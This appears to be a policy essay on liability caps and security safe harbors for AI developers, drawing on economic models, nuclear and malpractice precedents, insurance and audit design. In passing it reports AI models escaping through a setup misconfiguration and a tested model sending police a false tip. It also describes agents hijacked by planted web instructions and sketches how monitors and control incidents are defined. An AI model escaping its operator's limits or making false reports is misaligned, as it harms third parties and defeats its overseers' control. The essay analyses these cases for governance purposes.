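US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people harmed by defective ones sue in federal court. It does not appear to have passed either chamber. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a more recent draft by a House Democrat that would also make it easier for victims to claim damages from developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has written model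 bills for legislators who want to extend liability.

The SAFE AI Act is more relevant to a security program. It was still a discussion draft in early December, with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. The federal hacking law may not cover a developer that never meant its model to enter anyone's computer, and such a liability rule would fill that gap. It would also give developers a stronger reason to want relief from claims over model escapes, which is the type of relief that best fits a security program.

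Opponents of new protection can also point out that AI developers that sell to the armed forces can already use the government contractor defense, though it covers only a small part of their business. Under *Boyle*, the government must have approved reasonably precise specifications and the product must have met them. A model trained to the Pentagon's detailed requirements might qualify, but a general-purpose model licensed to the Pentagon probably would not, and the defense would not cover the version that the public uses. If a contract specified exactly how to guard a model and thieves took it anyway, the developer could try to use the defense, but it would have to persuade a court that the government, not the company, had made the decisions that left the weights exposed.

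## When liability protection raises security and when it lowers it

Dean Ball would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they meet a safety standard. Scott Bessent thinks developers are more careful when they expect to pay for the harm they cause. Both could be right, but about different companies, because the effect of protection depends mostly on how much a company would have to pay without it.

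Bessent's worry is a form of moral hazard. A liability cap works like a free insurance policy for the developer, except that the victims of a future breach provide the cover without having agreed to it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the usual ways ordinary insurers push customers to be careful, including deductibles, premiums that reflect each customer's own risk, monitoring, and refusing to pay customers who broke the policy's terms. Future victims can do none of this because they don't yet know who they are, so whoever runs the program has to do it for them.

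### How a company chooses its security

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) gives a formula for how much a company spends on care. The company spends x, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident does harm h, the victims sue with probability q, and the company owns assets y. The company picks the x that minimizes x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. This can be written as x + p(x)R, where R = q · min(h, y) is the company's reachable liability.

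The best choice for everyone would minimize x + p(x)h, which counts the whole harm. The two formulas agree only if the victims always sue and the company can pay in full. Otherwise R is smaller than h, and the company spends too little.

In a hypothetical example, a breach at an AI developer would cause $10 billion in harm, and the developer can choose among three levels of security.

| Security | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of a breach | Expected harm per year |
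|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $20 million | 2% | $200 million |
| The program's standard | $100 million | 1% | $100 million |
| High | $170 million | 0.2% | $20 million |

Cost and expected harm total $220 million for basic security, $200 million for the standard and $190 million for high security, so high security is best for society. Whether the developer chooses it depends on R. For simplicity, this example assumes that victims always sue and win, so R depends only on how much the developer can pay.

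The government now offers to limit what a developer owes after a breach to $1 billion if the developer meets the program's standard. The next table shows the yearly cost of security plus expected liability for each of three developers, in millions of dollars.

| Reachable liability | Basic | Standard, no cap | High, no cap | Standard with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 60 | 120 | 174 | 110 |
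| $5 billion | 120 | 150 | 180 | 110 |
| $10 billion | 220 | 200 | 190 | 110 |

The developer with $2 billion at stake keeps basic security because joining would cost it $50 million a year more. The developer with $5 billion at stake would also have chosen basic security, but the cap makes the standard $10 million cheaper, so it joins and halves its chance of a breach. The developer with $10 billion at stake would have chosen high security without the offer. It now saves $80 million a year by dropping to the standard, and its chance of a breach rises fivefold.

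### Where protection helps and where it harms

The turning points are the values of R at which two security levels cost the same. Without the cap, basic security costs 20 + 0.02R (in millions of dollars) and the standard costs 100 + 0.01R, so they cost the same when R is $8 billion. High security costs 170 + 0.002R, which equals the cost of the standard when R is $8.75 billion. With the cap, the standard costs $100 million plus 1% of $1 billion, or $110 million, whatever R is. Basic security costs the same amount when R is $4.5 billion. High security would also qualify for the cap, but it would cost $172 million, so no member chooses it.

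| Reachable liability | Without the offer | With the offer | Yearly chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $4.5 billion | Basic | Basic, does not join | Stays at 2% |
| $4.5 billion to $8 billion | Basic | Standard | Falls from 2% to 1% |
| $8 billion to $8.75 billion | Standard | Standard | Stays at 1% |
| Above $8.75 billion | High | Standard | Rises from 0.2% to 1% |

Protection therefore improves security only for companies that fear lawsuits enough to want the cap but not enough to have met the standard without it. If an AI developer's stolen model were used to attack hospitals, the developer's reachable liability might be only $14 million because the victims' case would be so hard to prove. That would put the developer low in the first row's range.

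A more generous offer would attract few more companies. Even with full immunity, members would still pay $100 million for the standard, so a company would join only if R exceeded $4 billion. The last $1 billion of protection lowers that threshold by only $500 million.

Companies in the third row join because they already comply. A developer with $8.5 billion at stake saves $75 million a year in expected liability without changing its security. The airport was in a similar position when it won SAFETY Act approval for a program that federal rules largely required. A count of members doesn't show how many companies improved, stayed the same, or got worse. In this example, five companies that drop from high security to the standard add as much expected harm as four companies remove by moving up to the standard from basic security.

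Defenders of protection can fairly reply that very few companies belong in the last row, because victims rarely recover nearly nine-tenths of what a disaster costs. But few companies can belong in the second row either, because those that do would also have to expect to pay billions.

### What happens to the victims

Liability protection can improve security and still leave the victims of a breach with less compensation. Before the developer with $5 billion at stake joins, its expected harm is $200 million a year and its expected payments are $100 million, so victims bear the other $100 million. After it joins, expected harm falls to $100 million and expected payments fall to $10 million, so victims bear $90 million. Victims as a group are slightly better off, but those who suffer a breach after the developer joins share $1 billion in compensation instead of $5 billion.

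If the same developer had $7 billion at stake, victims would have borne $60 million a year before it joined and would bear $90 million afterward, even though its security would improve. Victims break even when the developer has $5.5 billion at stake. Between $5.5 billion and $8 billion, the program prevents breaches but leaves victims worse off, unless someone else compensates them.

### A floor or a ceiling

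Shavell's model supports using regulation and liability together. Everyone must meet a minimum standard, and the fear of lawsuits pushes the most dangerous companies to exceed it. In one version of his numerical example, each party could do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, owned $80,000 and faced a 90% chance of suit. With regulation alone, the best standard required $86.12 of care. Adding liability lowered it to $70, because anyone who could do more than about $13,000 of harm would spend more than $70 anyway to reduce the risk of liability. If compliance brought immunity, those parties would spend only $70.

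Another version of his example supports liability protection. In it, each party owns only $60,000 and faces a 50% chance of suit, so liability is too weak to make anyone exceed the $86.12 standard. Immunity for complying would therefore not reduce care, although victims would lose their compensation. But the standard in that version is compulsory. Under a voluntary program, the same parties could ignore it and face only weak liability.

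The formula also assumes strict liability, but most suits over stolen data are for negligence. If courts accepted the program's standard as reasonable care, any company with more than $4 billion at stake would meet it without being offered protection, because meeting it would end the company's liability, and protection would add only certainty. If courts expected high security, protection would excuse companies from care the law already required.

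### Effects that the simple model leaves out

The example treats security as a one-time choice, but attackers improve. Suppose they find a new method that adds 0.2 percentage points to every company's yearly chance of a breach, and a $5 million tool would block it. Without the cap, a developer with $8.5 billion at stake would save $17 million a year in expected liability by buying the tool. Under the cap it would save only $2 million, so it would probably wait until the program required the tool. A standard that falls behind therefore delays security improvements even at companies that the offer did not affect at first.

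Caps can also fall behind inflation. California limited malpractice damages for pain and other noneconomic losses to $250,000 in 1975. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) calculated that the limit would have reached $1.257 million by the end of 2021 if the state had adjusted it for inflation.

A cap can also remove a developer's incentive to limit the harm from a breach. Suppose that keeping models on separate systems would reduce the harm from a theft from $10 billion to $3 billion. With a $1 billion cap, the developer would owe $1 billion either way. Bankruptcy removes the same incentive, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* notes, but a cap does so at a lower level of harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* distinguishes caps from proportional cuts in liability. A 90% cut would also reduce a $10 billion bill to $1 billion,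 but it would reduce a $3 billion bill to $300 million. At a 1% annual chance of a breach, separating the models would then save the developer an average of $7 million a year.

Protection can also encourage a company to take on riskier work. Suppose the developer with $10 billion at stake could earn $140 million a year from a project, before security and liability costs. It would decline the project without the cap, because those costs would be at least $190 million, but accept it with the cap, which lowers them to $110 million. Meeting the standard costs $100 million and still leaves $100 million of expected harm, so society loses $60 million a year unless the project has benefits that the developer does not collect.

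Limited assets cause a similar problem. Shavell (2005) found that people who cannot pay for the harm they might do take part in risky activities too often and too carelessly. A liability cap does little about this, because a company with $300 million in assets gains nothing from a $1 billion cap. If the program also required $1 billion of insurance, victims could collect more from that company than before, but it would have no reason to join. Voluntary programs therefore tend to miss the companies with the fewest assets.

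### The case for accepting more risk

The strongest theoretical defense of safe harbors starts from projects like the one in the example. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, consider a company deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. Some designs are safe and others need extra precautions, but courts sometimes confuse the two after an accident. A company with a safe design may therefore decide not to build because it fears a mistaken verdict. That matters when the public would gain more from the plant than the company would, for example through cleaner air.

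In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, a regulator examines each plant's design in advance and limits liability for the plants it judges safe. If the regulator never approves an unsafe plant, the best policy is to remove liability for approved plants entirely. If it sometimes does, full protection is still best as long as an unsafe plant would be worth having without the precautions. Otherwise, damages should be lower but not zero, so that they discourage some unsafe plants without stopping the safe ones. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that complete protection might suit vaccines and other medicines, but not airplanes.

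The argument assumes that the company's profit falls short of the public benefit and that the government can't pay the company directly. An AI developer could argue that its models help science and medicine in ways it can't charge for. That would justify protection as an incentive to develop models, but it doesn't follow that developers need protection before they will guard those models.

### The cap on nuclear operators' liability

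Nuclear power is the longest-running American example of a cap on liability for disasters. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when electric utilities were unwilling to build reactors without a limit on what they could owe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits the cap with helping to encourage private investment in nuclear plants.

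According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the owner of each nuclear plant site must buy as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million. If an accident causes more damage to the public than that, every large commercial reactor in the country contributes up to about $158 million. With 95 reactors, the two layers provide about $15.5 billion, and a possible 5% surcharge raises the total to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to pay the rest and from what source. The government can extend this protection to new reactors until the end of 2065.

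In return, owners must waive most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Supporters say this gives victims a secure and fast source of money, which a lawsuit against a bankrupt utility might not provide. However, each reactor owes at most $24.7 million of its contribution in any one year, which limits how fast the money can arrive.

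The shared pool spreads the cost of an accident among reactor owners. If one reactor caused $15.5 billion of damage, its owner would contribute $158 million for that reactor, or about 1% of the total. Owners of the other 94 reactors would pay nearly all the rest. Those owners have reason to want every plant to be safe, but each plant's owner decides how much to spend on its safety and would bear little of the public's loss from an accident there.

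The economist Anthony Heyes, writing for the Cato Institute (2002), points out that the owner would still suffer enormous losses from damage to the plant and to its own reputation. But he says these losses would come nowhere near the $100 billion of damage that a worst-case accident could do to others. Payments have never reached the cap. The largest total so far, about $71 million for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, was well within the first layer. But the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan has done more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the cap for an American accident involving three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion.

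Estimates of the cap's value to reactor owners vary widely. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell extrapolated from the premiums owners paid for mandatory coverage and calculated that the cap saved owners up to $33 million per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. In 1998, Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that calculation and cut the figure by a factor of about ten. Heyes later called both estimates unreliable at best, because the method assumes that insurers know the true odds of a catastrophe.

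In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office instead used engineers' estimates of accident risk and put the value at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Its published explanation does not support that figure, because it describes an accident that does $500 billion of damage three times in 100 million years, which averages only $15,000 a year. The office warned against treating its figure as precise.

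These numbers matter for safety as well as for the federal budget. If the cap saves an owner $600,000 a year, removing it would give the owner little reason to spend more on safety. If it saves $33 million a year, removing it could give the owner reason to take substantial precautions.

A low estimate also doesn't show that a cap would be harmless in another industry, because the odds of a nuclear accident already reflect strict regulation. Nobody may run a commercial reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so owners can't choose the nuclear equivalent of basic security, and the cap isn't needed as an incentive to meet the standard. Congress took a similar approach with the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. Taxpayers cover the contractors' whole liability for an accident, but the department can fine them for safety violations, and employees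 who knowingly and willfully break the rules can face criminal penalties.

Regulation doesn't remove moral hazard completely. In a Canadian court case in the 1990s over a similar liability cap, the economist Ralph Winter cited a memo from the utility Ontario Hydro as evidence that the company had discretion over safety even under regulation and looked for alternatives to spending more. Winter concluded that the cap made an accident more likely, but he could not say whether by 13% or 35%. Heyes found little or no hard evidence on the question in the United States either.

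In Europe, governments agree in advance to pay part of the loss from a nuclear accident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that under the Paris Convention, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the national government at least €500 million and a group of governments at least €300 million. These minimums total €1.5 billion, far less than the American pool. The same work warns that an AI version would invite disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". It can be harder to tell whether a cyberattack used a stolen model than whether a reactor exploded.

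### Whether caps make people less careful

Medicine offers the best evidence on how people respond to caps on liability, because many states have limited malpractice damages and researchers can compare patients' injuries before and after. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether a greater risk of being sued was associated with better care. Most found no link. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link. Five of 12 studies of other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction, found a significant link in some analyses.

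*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, argued that the review's design may have favored finding no effect. The review combined studies of major and minor legal changes, and doctors often don't know about changes to their state's law, such as a new cap, so they can't respond to them.

Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found evidence on the other side when they compared five states that capped noneconomic damages between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not. In a 2015 review for Jotwell, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom reports that avoidable injuries in the five states' hospitals rose by 10% to 15% across a broad range of measures. The rise was gradual and deaths did not visibly increase, so studies that looked only at deaths, or only at the first years after a cap, could have missed it. However, the injury counts came from billing records,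 and some other change in those states could explain the rise. In the published version, *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) also found that caps were associated with more preventable injuries.

Any effect is a little surprising, because a doctor's reachable liability is small. Engstrom notes that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, that insurance usually pays, and that a doctor's premium typically doesn't depend on past claims. Doctors also have professional and moral reasons to take care. The many studies that found no effect are therefore weak evidence about a large company that pays its own damages. They fit the model's first row, where liability is too low for a cap to change behavior.

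*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) offers more encouraging evidence for defenders of safe harbors. Caps on damages did not appear to worsen care, and neither did changes that let doctors meet a lower standard. But care may have improved where the law began to hold doctors to a higher one. A clear and demanding standard may thus affect behavior more than the size of the damages does. However, those doctors risked liability if they didn't meet the standard, while a company can decline to join a voluntary program.

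Evidence from car accidents is just as divided. Some researchers found that deaths rose markedly after New Zealand and Quebec replaced lawsuits between drivers with no-fault insurance. Others who studied American states with no-fault laws found no effect.

### Whether insurers can replace the fear of lawsuits

Defenders of a liability cap can argue that required insurance restores the incentive to be careful. In 2012 the federal government gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market, expecting insurers to find out which defenses worked and reward companies for using them.

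The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that it did little to strengthen security. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its defenses may pay the same as before. These insurers also rely on questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, which suggests that they did not understand the risk well enough to price it.

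Insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks helped make multi-factor authentication standard, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. That measure is cheap, and insurers can easily ask about it on a form. Checking whether a developer has really isolated its training network would take skilled inspectors and a lot of time.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, thinks insurers could do better with catastrophes than with routine losses. He favors a single specialized insurer, ideally owned by the few leading developers it covers. It could afford expert inspections and would not have to lower its standards to win customers. He doubts that such an insurer would form without a government mandate, so his proposal depends on compulsion, much as the nuclear system does.

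Another difficulty is that insurance may not cover theft by a foreign state. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers exclude state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. The SAFETY Act ties its liability cap to the insurance a seller can reasonably buy. If an AI program copied that rule, the cap could be lowest for the thefts insurers are least willing to cover, and no insurer would check the developer's defenses against them.

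## How a security safe harbor for AI developers could be built

An AI developer could ask DHS today to approve its security program under the SAFETY Act, as stadiums and airports have done. It might well succeed, but the approval would probably not protect the developer from lawsuits after a theft of model weights. A useful safe harbor would therefore need a new law.

### Testing the SAFETY Act on an AI developer

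To qualify, a security program must have the specific purpose of countering terrorism. DHS has applied this test generously. JD Supra's *Background on the SAFETY Act* notes that DHS has approved even methods of planning for cyberattacks. A developer guards its weights mostly against spies, criminals and competitors, but it could truthfully add that terrorists might use a stolen model to attack a power grid.

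The definition of terrorism is a bigger obstacle. The theft of a model by a foreign spy agency is unlawful and does financial harm, but to count as terrorism it must also use methods meant to cause "mass destruction, injury or other loss", and the agency may only want the model. Security Boulevard's *SAFETY Act* (2018) interprets "other loss" so broadly that almost any cyberattack qualifies, including phishing. Most online fraud would then be terrorism too, so a Secretary of Homeland Security would have good reason to reject that interpretation. In written testimony, Finch (2015) stressed that the Secretary has broad discretion over which unlawful, harmful acts trigger the protection, so whether espionage is covered could depend on who holds the office.

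Most of the lawsuits would come after someone had used the stolen model. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals would fit the definition much better than the theft. But under the U.S. Code's *Risk management*, the Act limits only claims over an attack in which the approved technology was "deployed in defense against or response or recovery from such act". The developer's program defended its own computers, not the hospitals'. The developer could answer that guarding the weights is a defense against any attack made with them. It could also ask the Secretary to treat the theft and the attack as a single act, since the Department of Homeland Security accepted in 2006 that an act of terrorism may consist of several actions in different places. This second argument would be weaker if spies stole the weights and a criminal gang later obtained a copy.

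The Act fits escapes by a developer's own model worst of all, because nobody may have intended any harm.

Congress could loosen the definition. A bill in the Congressional Record (2018) would have extended the Act to a "qualifying cyber incident", using another federal law's definition of "incident". That definition includes anything that jeopardizes the confidentiality of information without lawful authority, so it would clearly cover copying model weights. The bill would also have made the Secretary's determination a final agency action, which people can usually challenge in court.

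The Secretary could still have denied protection by never deciding. In comments published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business coalition objected to this, called DHS's approach to invoking the Act opaque, and asked for a clear process. The coalition was willing to have the law state that declaring a cyber incident would not affect other programs, such as federal terrorism insurance. That would make a declaration easier but no more certain. A new law could instead list the covered events in advance and let a court decide whether one had happened.

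### Which claims to cover

A program that covered both theft and escapes would need to define each. Theft is easy to define. For escapes, a legislature could borrow from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary federal guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued in October 2026. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. The incident need not affect anyone outside the company.

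The definition leaves out an agent that an outsider has hijacked, for example by planting instructions in a web page the agent reads, because the agencies count that agent's actions as instructed. That distinction makes sense for engineers looking for the cause of an incident, but a hospital with broken equipment suffers the same harm either way. A law that used the definition unchanged would lead to expensive arguments over whether the agent had acted on its own.

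Limiting the liability relief to harms that the required security helps prevent would keep the safe harbor fair to victims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead see the best case for a liability shield in deliberate misuse by users that a developer could not plausibly have prevented even with the best practices. They warn that a broad shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. Their reasoning about misuse also applies to a theft that no developer could have stopped.

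### A standard that can rise

The new program could use RAND's security levels to set a goal for theft, such as stopping the routine operations of leading states. The October guidance is a candidate for the part of the standard that deals with escapes. It contains ten practices, arranged in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Its technical advice includes:

- giving an agent access only to what its task requires
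- restricting its network connections to an approved list and sending them through a monitored gateway
- blocking channels through which someone could copy the weights or run the model unobserved
- building a way to stop the agent quickly
- assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup

The last item addresses the kind of misconfiguration that let Anthropic's models out. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance also warns against relying only on other AI systems to watch the model. Developers would have to make real changes to meet that recommendation. Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organization METR, told Congress in October that they had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there was so much data.

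The guidance would need rewriting before a court or an inspector could apply it. Several practices apply only "where possible", and none sets a threshold that a developer clearly passes or fails. An inspector can't easily determine whether an agent had more access than its task required, but can test whether a machine holding model weights can send more than a set amount of data in a day.

A standard precise enough to test will go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that ordinary standards change over years while AI capabilities change within months, and recommend fixing the goals while letting the required practices change. The law could name a goal, direct an agency to revise the practices at least once a year, and, as Ohio does, give developers a deadline for adopting each revision. NIST has begun planning some of this work. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists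 as future tasks an update of NIST's general guide to incident response and possible new resources for model developers.

Alternatively, developers could write their own standards. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes this approach in California's frontier AI law, under which companies design their risk management and government bodies verify their claims. The approach suits a law meant to produce evidence about risks, but it is a poor fit for a safe harbor because a developer could earn liability protection by promising little and keeping its promise.

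### Who inspects, and how closely

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of AI developers. Each level indicates how confident the auditor is in the findings, so an audit with a high assurance level could still find that a developer's security is very poor. RAND's levels are a separate scale that ranks the strength of a company's defenses.

| Assurance level | What the auditor does | What the audit can catch | Rough cost | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 |
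|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests one system for weeks or a few months, relying heavily on the company's statements | Glaring gaps | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| 2 | Spends months on internal records, logs and staff interviews | Negligence, and practices that differ from written policy | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Stays for years, with access to any system or decision | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
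| 4 | Verifies continuously, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate, well-resourced deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The authors call the cost estimates very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels depend on large investments. Some contributors also work for organizations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing. Even so, the estimates suggest that inspecting security would cost far less than providing it.

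A safe harbor would need at least level 2, because a level 1 auditor mostly relies on what the company says. But a level 2 auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively lying, and a valuable legal reward gives it a reason to lie. To address this, the safe harbor could follow the customs partnership, which gives importers larger benefits after a visit than after a review of their paperwork. A developer could get modest relief for passing a level 2 audit and more for passing level 3.

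The inspection should cover the whole company. Brundage and colleagues describe how an auditor can examine a developer's public service, find it well protected, and miss poorly protected weights in an internal system or a customer's data center. An auditor could have made this mistake under SB 813's early certificates because they applied to single models.

Independence is harder to arrange when few people have the necessary skills. The same paper proposes barring lead auditors from owning shares in the developer, requiring waiting periods for people who move between the auditor and the developer, and forbidding payment that depends on the result. It adds that even a fixed fee may not be enough, since an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A government office could solve this by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors. The paper also calls for a public body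 to inspect the auditors' work, like the one Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

Johnson reports complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on a few little-known research organizations as inspectors instead of established cybersecurity firms. A program covering theft and escapes would need both, because the cybersecurity firms know more about keeping intruders out and the research organizations know more about how models behave. It would also need intelligence agencies to tell the inspectors what foreign spies are trying.

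Auditors have much less money than developers, so they may refuse the riskiest jobs for fear of being sued. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow best practices, as long as this does not leave a harm for which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. A safe harbor for developers could easily create such a gap, because if a careless auditor approves a careless developer and the law protects both, the victims have nobody to sue. One solution is to keep auditors liable up to a fixed amount that they can insure.

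### Insurance that may not exist

If an AI program tied its liability cap to available insurance, as the SAFETY Act does, the size of the cap would be uncertain. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harms from ordinary policies, while others have begun to sell AI-specific policies. They expect insurance to work best for the everyday risks of using AI systems, and less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. So even though AI policies exist, a developer may not be able to buy cover for a cyberattack that a foreign state carries out with stolen weights.

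DHS may let a seller insure itself by setting aside its own money for claims, but it cannot require this when suitable insurance is unavailable. Under the same rule, even a very rich AI developer could have a low liability cap. A new law could instead set the amount directly, for example at $1 billion, and let developers meet it with insurance, a bank guarantee or their own funds. A developer that had to pay the first $200 million itself would still have a reason to be careful even if its insurer never inspected anything.

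### How a developer could lose its protection

Even fraud may not remove the SAFETY Act's liability cap. An AI program could be stricter and withdraw all protection from a developer that lied to its inspectors, was grossly negligent, or ignored a known threat, as Utah's law does. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. A court could make the same assumption if a developer's logs were missing.

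Strict conditions also make the protection less valuable. DHS generally avoids attaching conditions to its approvals, because companies complained that a plaintiff could always find one they had broken. But it warns that sellers may be unable to use the protections in court if their technology no longer conforms to its approval and they don't fix it. A developer with thousands of employees will regularly break some rule. A reasonable compromise is to withdraw protection only if a violation contributed to a model's theft or escape, and to make the developer prove that it didn't.

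Late reporting could be another ground. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* proposes that developers notify the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Hoefer describes a case in which a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. A 24-hour limit starting at the event would have expired in July. A limit starting at discovery would have expired in the fall, but it would give developers with poor monitoring more time. The program could require good monitoring separately and start the clock when a developer with such monitoring would have noticed the incident.

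Hoefer also notes that a plaintiff can learn from a candid report what failed and what the engineers knew. A developer that reports on time to keep its protection may therefore lose its lawsuit if the report is honest. A liability cap reduces this conflict by limiting what the developer can owe, even if the report helps the plaintiff.

### When protection expires

A SAFETY Act approval usually lasts five years, which is too long for a company whose systems change every week. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose examining slow-changing matters such as governance and general security once or twice a year, reviewing major changes and incidents as they happen, and using automated monitoring for the rest. A certificate would lapse automatically when an important assumption behind it stopped being true, for example because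 the developer moved its weights to a new data center.

The law would also have to specify the date on which compliance is judged. If thieves copy the weights in 2027 and use them to attack a hospital in 2029, the developer's security in 2029 is irrelevant to the theft. Protection should therefore depend on whether the developer was complying at the time of the theft. A developer that left the program in 2028 would keep its protection for the earlier theft but have none for later ones, even if the thieves took only an old model. This would give developers a reason to keep guarding models they no longer sell.

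### Who pays victims above the cap

A legislature could have taxpayers, rather than victims, cover some or all of the losses above the cap, as they do for contractors the government indemnifies under Public Law 85-804. Taxpayers would then carry a risk that the developer controls, so the government would have a strong reason to inspect closely. The Department of Homeland Security has said that indemnity under Public Law 85-804 and SAFETY Act protection can apply to the same technology for different risks.

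Developers could also share the cost of a disaster through a pool, as the owners of nuclear reactors do. If five developers each promised to pay up to $1 billion after a disaster, the pool could cover $5 billion. Each member would bear a fifth of a large loss, compared with about 1% for a reactor owner, so developers would have more reason to insist that the others were careful. But they are competitors and would hesitate to let each other inspect their operations, so the pool's inspectors would have to report to it without revealing trade secrets.

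### One theft under three designs

Suppose again that a foreign state attacks American hospitals with a stolen model, leaving $500 million in claims that courts would recognize. If the victims can show which model the attackers used, they have a 14% chance of winning, given the probabilities used earlier for duty, carelessness and the cause of the theft. The developer would therefore pay $70 million on average.

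The table compares this with three designs. It assumes the developer has a 50% chance of proving afterward that it met the standard, and a presumption of reasonable care cuts the victims' chance of proving carelessness from 40% to 10%. The cap is $200 million. The last row shows the result if the developer must also give up its legal defenses, as reactor owners do after a severe accident.

| Design | What the developer does before the theft | Victims' chance of winning | Payment if they win | Average payment |
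|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | Whatever it chooses | 14% | $500 million | $70 million |
| Defense judged afterward | Follows the standard and keeps records; nobody checks | 7% | $500 million | $35 million |
| Presumption after inspection | Passes regular inspections and fixes what they find | 3.5% | $500 million | $17.5 million |
| Cap with insurance | Passes inspections and sets aside or insures $200 million | 14% | $200 million | $28 million |
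| Cap with insurance, defenses waived | The same | 100% | $200 million | $200 million |

The defense judged afterward costs the least to run, but it produces the least security because the developer may not learn that its program is inadequate until it is in court. The table probably also overstates the defense's value to the developer, because the developer will likely fail to prove compliance in the same cases where victims have the best evidence of carelessness.

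The presumption requires real security work beforehand and leaves a badly behaved developer exposed to the full $500 million. It is harsh on victims, who on average recover a quarter of what they would without the program. Giving victims the inspection reports would help them, though it might make the developer less open with its inspectors.

The ordinary cap leaves victims worse off only when they win, and a pool or a public fund could then pay the remaining $300 million. If the developer also waives its defenses, victims do much better than under current law, because they collect $200 million without proving carelessness. But that version gives the developer no relief, because its average payment nearly triples.

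None of these offers is worth much per year. Assuming, as before, a 2% yearly chance of such an attack and a 20% chance of tracing it to the stolen model, the presumption would save the developer about $210,000 a year, less than the cheapest level 1 audit. The cap with defenses waived would cost the developer an extra $520,000 a year. A program that also covered escapes would be worth more.

### Rewards that leave liability in place

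A government can use its purchasing to pay for security without reducing what victims can recover. Brundage and colleagues recommend that agencies require audits when they buy AI services, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defense. They also recommend that agencies require developers to carry explicit insurance for AI-related risks. Suppose strong protection of model weights costs a developer $200 million a year. If agencies buy $2 billion of its services a year and it earns a 10% profit on them, those contracts bring in enough profit to cover that cost, and hundreds of times what the presumption would save it. An agency can also stop buying when a developer fails an inspection, without waiting for a theft.

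An agency planning a purchase can already ask DHS for a notice that the technology will presumably qualify under the SAFETY Act, and the winning bidder then gets a faster review. An agency buying AI services could similarly announce the required level of security in advance, so that developers would know what they would gain from investing in it.

A certificate can have commercial value even without legal relief. JD Supra's *A Shield From Cyber Liability* argues that SAFETY Act approval can work as a seal of approval outside litigation. A bank choosing between two AI developers might prefer the one that had passed an independent inspection, particularly if the bank's insurer asked about the inspection.

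Purchasing rewards work better than liability relief when a developer has little to fear from lawsuits, as with stolen weights, and the government is a large enough customer to influence its decisions. They give no incentive to a developer that doesn't sell to the government. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a company that does not prioritize selling to businesses, or releasing models at all, yet its weights might still be well worth stealing. Relief from claims over escapes might be a stronger incentive for such a company, though it too would matter little if the company did not fear being sued.

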